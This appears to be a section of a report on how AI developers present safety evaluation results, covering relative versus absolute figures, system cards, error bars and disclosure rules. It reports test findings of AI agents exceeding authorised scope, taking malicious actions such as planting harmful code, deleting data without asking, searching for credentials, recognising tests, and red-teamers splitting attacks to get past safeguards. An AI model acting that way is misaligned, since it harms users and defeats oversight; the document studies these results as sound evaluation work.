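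A label can also change what people think of an AI system without changing how much it influences them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Those who saw a warning about this tendency trusted the chatbot slightly less, with effects of −0.11 to −0.18. The warnings had little effect on whether they accepted its advice. Similarly, a buyer could agree that a safety score has limits and still choose the product with the highest score.

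Positive labels have had mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier research in which some trust labels increased confidence and others had no effect. In one account, a label helps only when people doubt the product. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word didn't significantly change their judgements of specific situations, but "trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

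*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels on AI-generated images in news posts. The labels helped people reject false claims illustrated by labelled images. But the finding most relevant to absolute safety is that when some posts had labels, people became more likely to believe false claims illustrated by unlabelled AI images. They treated the missing label as a sign that the post was genuine.

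The same thing could happen with capability tiers. If a company publicises that one model is "High" or "Critical", buyers may assume that its other models are safe, when the company may have found only that they fall below that threshold. No experiment has confirmed that buyers reason this way, but the image study gives a reason to test whether they do.

These AI experiments measured outcomes such as trust, recall, usability, persuasion and the quality of written arguments. None set out to test whether people mistake a relative safety result for an absolute one. The evidence for that mistake comes mainly from medicine, as with the gynaecologists who took a 25% reduction to mean 250 women in 1,000.

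### How far the older findings apply to AI

The medical findings apply best to harms that are common enough to count. A company that has measured how often its chatbot mishandles conversations about suicide knows the equivalent of a patient's starting risk. It can publish the rates from before and after an update, so that readers don't have to guess what "65% fewer" refers to.

Benchmark scores need more work, such as the weighting by real-world requests that Yu and colleagues propose, before anyone can present them this way. Drug trials more often record the harm itself, such as a heart attack, so a format that works for their results can't make up for missing data on how a benchmark score relates to injuries.

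Catastrophes have no known base rate to report. Suppose experts agree that a new safeguard halves the yearly chance of a disaster but think the original chance could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000. The absolute reduction is then between one in two million and one in 2,000, a thousandfold range. Reporting the absolute reduction would show this uncertainty but wouldn't lessen it.

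The climate and intelligence experiments are a better guide here, because those reports also contain expert judgements about events that nobody can repeat in a trial. The results support printing a range beside "very low". But the participants judged only four terms, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the IPCC's lowest category covers everything below 1%, so a chance of one in 200 and a chance of one in a billion would both be "exceptionally unlikely". The experiments didn't test whether the public can use a range such as "between one in a million and one in 1,000".

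The research on trust has a similar gap. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about numbers, such as how many people are unemployed, and recommend further research on how people respond to information about the quality of the evidence. In AI safety, uncertainty about the quality of the evidence is often the larger problem. An interval around a violation rate can reflect the uncertainty from testing only 1,000 prompts, but it can't show that the prompts were unrealistic or that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

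None of the 35 studies in the Cochrane review involved policymakers or measured what people did afterwards. Doctors did no better than consumers, so expertise in a subject may not protect officials either. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), researchers interviewed people who use AI evaluations, and everyone working in policy stressed the need for clear conclusions because they have little time for technical details. These readers are the most likely to see only the headline, but the researchers have yet to test systematically how well people can use the cards.

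A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take a model whose violations fell from 10 to 2 per 1,000 prompts and show one group of buyers "80% fewer violations", a second group both rates and a third group a grade. They could then ask each group how many harmful answers to expect in 1,000 similar prompts and whether the model is safe enough for a school. If the format changed the perceived improvement as much as it did in the Cochrane review (a standardized difference of 0.41), comparing two formats would require only about 94 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

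## Model cards and evaluation reports: which conventions help

Developers already publish model cards or system cards, which have room for both rates, a range and the conditions of a test. Recent cards contain many of the figures that announcements and news reports leave out, though not always in a form that readers can use.

### From model card to system card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each trained model to come with a page or two describing its intended uses, how its makers had tested it and where it might fail. They were particularly worried that a good average score could hide poor results for one group, so one of their examples, a model that detects smiles in photographs, has its errors reported separately for younger and older men and women. They also asked for confidence intervals where possible, which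 a developer omits by publishing only a failure rate.

People use a chatbot for almost anything, unlike a smile detector, so developers added tests of dangerous knowledge, of responses to harmful requests and, later, of agents that act on a computer. OpenAI and Anthropic now call the document a system card, and it also covers the filters and instructions around the model. The document was once a page or two long, but the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

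### What two cards from September 2026 report

Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI published OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual baseline | An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Other recent Claude models |
| Sample sizes | Given for some tests, such as 54,218 simulated coding tasks | Given for some tests, such as 160 conversations about influence operations |
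| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests | A ± figure beside most rates of harmful responses, not defined in the tables |
| Warning | Error rates on hard tests don't represent ordinary use | Grading of harmful requests is deliberately conservative |

Both companies update their tests and report new scores for older models. This makes comparisons within a card fairer, but readers can't reliably compare percentages across successive cards. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones.

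Outside testers' results need a clear definition of failure as well as a sample size. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to build working cyberattacks. The firm reported 11 possible breaks in the safeguards. Anthropic judged one to be permitted work on fixing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into pieces that each looked innocent. Four of those sessions led to a working attack, always with help from a second, weaker model. The count is 11, 10, 4 or 0, depending on whether it covers reported breaks, breaks that survived Anthropic's review, working attacks or working attacks by Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic describes each step, so readers can choose the count that fits their question.

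### Error bars and small differences

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Anthropic researcher Evan Miller explains how to calculate ranges for test scores. He treats a test's questions as a sample of all the questions testers could have asked, since a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. If two models answered the same questions, he recommends comparing them question by question. Variations on one theme, like the repeated attacks on Claude Code's auto mode, should count as a cluster.

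Error bars mainly keep people from mistaking a small difference for a real one. The review by Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used error bars or similar tools to compare results. Small differences have also become more common among the leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which these models' scores were close together on 29.

Practice has improved since Miller's paper, though not necessarily because of it. Even so, a range needs a label saying what it represents. Anthropic reports that 94.67% ± 0.73% of Fable 5.1's responses through the API were harmless, compared with 96.34% ± 0.16% for Claude Opus 5. If Anthropic calculated both margins in the same simple way, it tested about a fifteenth as many responses from Fable 5.1 as from Opus 5. The table doesn't give the number of responses, so readers can't check this.

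The usual formula for a 95% margin also fails near the ends of the scale:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of tests. When p is 100%, the margin is zero, even if n is only 10. In Anthropic's child safety results, one score of 99.90% has a margin of 0.15%, so its range extends above 100%, and perfect scores have no margin. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84% ± 6% of the time through the API and 100% of the time on claude.ai, the consumer site. If the 6% is a 95% margin, the API test had about 140 conversations. By the rule of three, a perfect score on a test that size can't rule out a failure rate of about 2%.

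### With and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report test results from before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work. A reader with only one set can mistake a weak model for a well-protected one, or a capable model for an unprotected one.

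Bowen and colleagues measured four older models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with multiple-choice questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

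o1 would rank equal to GPT-4o on the knowledge test alone and equal to Gemini on the refusal test alone. Both tests are needed to show that o1 had dangerous knowledge and usually withheld it. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in, and they describe the exercise as a proof of concept.

The September cards show that safeguards can even reverse a comparison. Anthropic tested its models through the API without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and on claude.ai with one. Subtracting its harmless rates from 100% gives the failures:

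| | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Fable 5.1 compared with Opus 5 | 46% more failures | 68% fewer failures |

Anthropic could truthfully have announced either percentage. A company building its own product on the API needs the first column, and a parent whose adult child uses the website needs the second. Neither column reflects all the safeguards that Anthropic applies in practice, such as real-time monitoring.

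OpenAI's reported improvement also depends on how the agent was set up. It gave agents workplace tasks designed to tempt them into mistakes such as unauthorised purchases. Without a policy telling the agent when to ask for confirmation, the rate of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for Astra, a reduction of 82%. With the policy, which most users have by default, the rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%, a reduction of about 63%.

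Testing the layers separately can also reveal a broken one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of how OpenAI's newest model responded to requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Every version with full safeguards refused every request. But when OpenAI switched off the outer filters on an early version, the model itself rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every test request even without those filters. The results with full safeguards alone would not have shown that one of the two layers had barely been working.

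### The score that would have changed the decision

In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, to address the unexplained conclusions that Stein-Perlman criticised. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. The criteria cover topics including how testers drew out the model's best performance, how well people did on the same test and how the developer interpreted the results. Developers can use the criteria to write reports, and outsiders can use them to judge reports.

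The problem remained in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes several of Anthropic's results on whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could replace rare biological experts. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

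Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have put the model above it. Without an answer, readers can see that the model improved but not how far it remains below the threshold. The 13 participants were also estimating what they could have done without help, which is weaker evidence than results from a control group that actually worked without it.

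A developer could fix this by writing down in advance which results would change its conclusion. Doing so would not have prevented the flaw in Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial, where the upper threshold was impossible to reach. But readers could discover that flaw only because Anthropic had published the threshold and the control group's score.

### Matching the claim to the test

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford HAI guide for policymakers, proposes asking what a company claims, what it tested and whether the two match. The guide applies this to GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%. It concludes that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but gives weaker support to a claim about science in general and very little to a claim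 about general reasoning.

The guide is mainly about abilities, but the method also works for safety claims. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in a new test, compared with 0% for Astra.

The system card describes what appears to be the same test, in which OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. It gives Sol's rate as 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. Astra never attacked that target. OpenAI warns in the card that this "provides limited evidence about other tasks", because the test involved only two planted services. OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limits six days after publication.

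Other results in the card show why the warning matters. UK AISI tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. It still took such actions in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the institute doesn't know whether it would do the same in reality. Even so, the zero can't support a claim that Astra stays within its authorised target.

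The claim "the world's most aligned model" is a documented misreading if it rests on this comparison, because the test covers only one other OpenAI model and a worldwide ranking would need results for competitors' models. OpenAI presents the test as only one of the ways it checks alignment.

Averaging results into a single safety score is also an overreach, because a company with thorough documentation and weak safeguards could score the same as one with strong safeguards and no documentation. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends separate results for what a model can do, how it behaves under attack and what its developer discloses.

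*EvalSafetyGap* also recommends fixing the number of attempts before testing attacks. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks. In Gray Swan's test, attackers had an estimated success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario. The number of attempts explains part of the gap, since a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would become about 3% over 15 independent attempts. The rest probably comes from differences between the attacks, and averaging the two results would produce a meaningless number.

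### One entry in full

Suppose a developer wants to announce "70% fewer harmful responses" from its new chatbot. A full entry in the system card, with invented figures, could look like this.

| | |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version B gave fewer harmful responses than version A to difficult messages about self-harm |
| Version B | 6 of 400 (1.5%, interval 0.7–3.2%) |
| Version A, the baseline | 20 of 400 (5.0%, interval 3.3–7.6%) |
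| Relative reduction | 70% (interval about 26–88%) |
| Absolute reduction | 3.5 percentage points (interval about 1–6) |
| Conditions | English, one message per conversation, API, no system prompt, filters off |
| With filters on | 1 of 400 for version B and 4 of 400 for version A, too few to compare |
| Scoring | An AI judge marked every response, and clinicians rechecked all the failures and 100 of the passes |
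| Date | Both versions tested on November 9, 2026 |
| Exposure | About 2 million messages about self-harm a month |
| What the result can't show | The failure rate in ordinary use, in long conversations or in other languages, or whether anyone came to harm |

All the intervals are 95% intervals. Those for the two rates use Wilson's method, which stays between 0% and 100% and still gives a range when there are no failures. The interval for the relative reduction starts from the ratio of the two rates, 1.5% / 5.0% = 0.3. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of a ratio, whose standard error here is:

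√(1/6 − 1/400 + 1/20 − 1/400) ≈ 0.46

The logarithm of 0.3 is about −1.20. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.46 and converting back from logarithms gives ratios from 0.12 to 0.74, or reductions of 26% to 88%. The six failures contribute most of the uncertainty, because 1/6 is by far the largest term. With ten times as many prompts and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 60–77%.

This calculation treats the two sets of responses as independent. If both versions answered the same 400 prompts, Miller's question-by-question comparison would usually be more precise. Suppose both versions failed on the same 5 prompts, version A alone failed on another 15, and version B alone failed on 1. The interval for the absolute reduction would shrink from 1.1–5.9 points to about 1.6–5.4.

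Repeating scenarios has the opposite effect. If the 400 prompts were 80 scenarios, each worded five ways, with a correlation of 0.5 between the wordings, the test would provide only as much information as about 133 unrelated prompts. The interval for the relative change would then run from a 94% reduction to a 43% increase, so the developer could not be confident that version B was any better. A card should therefore give the number of scenarios as well as prompts.

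The exposure figure shows what the developer still needs to find out. If the 400 prompts were a random sample of real messages about self-harm, version B would give about 30,000 harmful responses a month, with an interval of about 14,000 to 65,000. But the prompts were deliberately hard, so the true number is probably lower. The developer would have to score a random sample of real conversations to estimate it.

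The version and date matter because the product will change, and MLCommons already requires companies to give both when they quote its grades. The row with the filters on is the closest to what customers use, but the test was too small for a reliable comparison, because a difference of one failure against four could easily be chance.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It doesn't require the summaries to include a baseline, a sample size or a confidence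 interval.

The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The invented entry about self-harm would fall outside this definition, and so would most of the results in companies' product announcements.

The EU's Code of Practice requires more of the detail that prevents misreading. In its report to the AI Office, a developer must explain how it ran and scored its tests, and how the scores compare with those of people, where that applies, and across model versions and test settings. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. But the Code entitles the public to a summary at most, so buyers and journalists see the baselines sent to the regulator only if the developer chooses to publish them.

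Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document, describes how the company complies with both sets of rules. The company's model cards already go beyond California's minimum requirements by reporting everyday harms with margins of error.

### Length, precision and secrecy

More disclosure makes cards longer, and even specialists skip parts of a 319-page document. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz passes over material that had changed little since earlier cards and says he concentrates on what is new. This is sensible, but it replaces an absolute question (how safe is the model?) with a relative one (what has changed?). If a serious weakness never gets worse, reviewers have less reason to mention it each time. A one-page list of the most important current failure rates, in the same order in every card, would make an unchanged weakness harder to miss.

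Precise figures can also give readers too much confidence. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the tests wrongly. No confidence interval in the original card could have accounted for that error. OpenAI recorded the correction in a dated change log, a convention it kept in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A log helps only people who return to the card or quote it later, but it takes almost no effort to keep.

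The hardest objection to answer is that few people read the card. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and used an AI monitor to flag behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported this as "roughly half as many flags" in more than 54,000 tasks.

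The summary is accurate, and it keeps the baseline and the number of tasks. But it omits that the rate fell from about 1 in 740 tasks to 1 in 1,600, and that the 53% reduction has an interval of about 30% to 69% if the two runs are treated as independent. It also omits that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, and that it showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, the reduction was about 57%, so the signs OpenAI could detect don't explain the improvement.

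Caveats get lost when they stand apart from the number, so the missing information is best stated alongside it. "34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, down from 73" is about as short as "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour", and a journalist who copied it would copy both rates. The invented developer could similarly write "6 harmful responses to 400 hard test messages, down from 20". Neither version includes the interval, but small counts such as 6 and 20 give readers some warning that chance could matter.

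Disclosure can also help attackers. Publishing the exact prompts that broke a model's safeguards would be reckless, and a high score for weapons knowledge could show attackers which model to target. Bowen and colleagues prefer that companies publish the scores, but accept as a minimum that they disclose only whether a model crossed a dangerous threshold. They also propose that government institutes test the models without safeguards.

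Publishing most of the details that prevent misreading carries little security risk. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a test had 400 prompts, that the baseline was version A or that the margin is a 95% interval, so a developer that withholds these details cannot credibly cite security as the reason. Detailed methods and failed safeguards are riskier to publish, but an outside reviewer with full access, like METR in its last review of Anthropic, can check what is withheld.

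### Which conventions have evidence from readers?

Some of these conventions have support from experiments, mostly in other fields. The case for others rests on reasoning and examples.

| Convention | Misreading it targets | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Both rates beside the ratio | Overestimating the improvement | Medical studies found that a relative reduction alone makes the same benefit seem larger |
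| A numerical range beside words such as "very low" | Reading the words differently from the author | Experiments with climate and intelligence reports found better agreement |
| An interval beside a score | Treating the score as exact | People noticed ranges around official statistics but seemed to pay little attention to their width |
| A short card in front of a long report | Missing the main points | People wrote better-argued emails about AI systems, but the study didn't test their grasp of risk |
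| Results with and without safeguards | Mistaking a weak model for a protected one | Argued for by Bowen and colleagues, using four models |
| The score that would change the conclusion | Accepting a verdict without its reasoning | Argued for by critics of the reports |
| Claims matched to tests | Stretching a narrow result | Argued for by Salaudeen and colleagues, using GPQA |
| Separate results instead of one safety score | Hiding a weakness in an average | Argued for in *EvalSafetyGap*, using a survey of research |

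The conventions in the lower half of the table are still worth adopting, because readers cannot use unpublished information. If Anthropic had reported only one setting, nobody could have noticed the reversal between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. But reporting both settings only lets an attentive reader avoid the mistake. A busy buyer who sees two columns with opposite results may pick the better-looking one, and preventing that depends on labels that show which column describes the product on sale.
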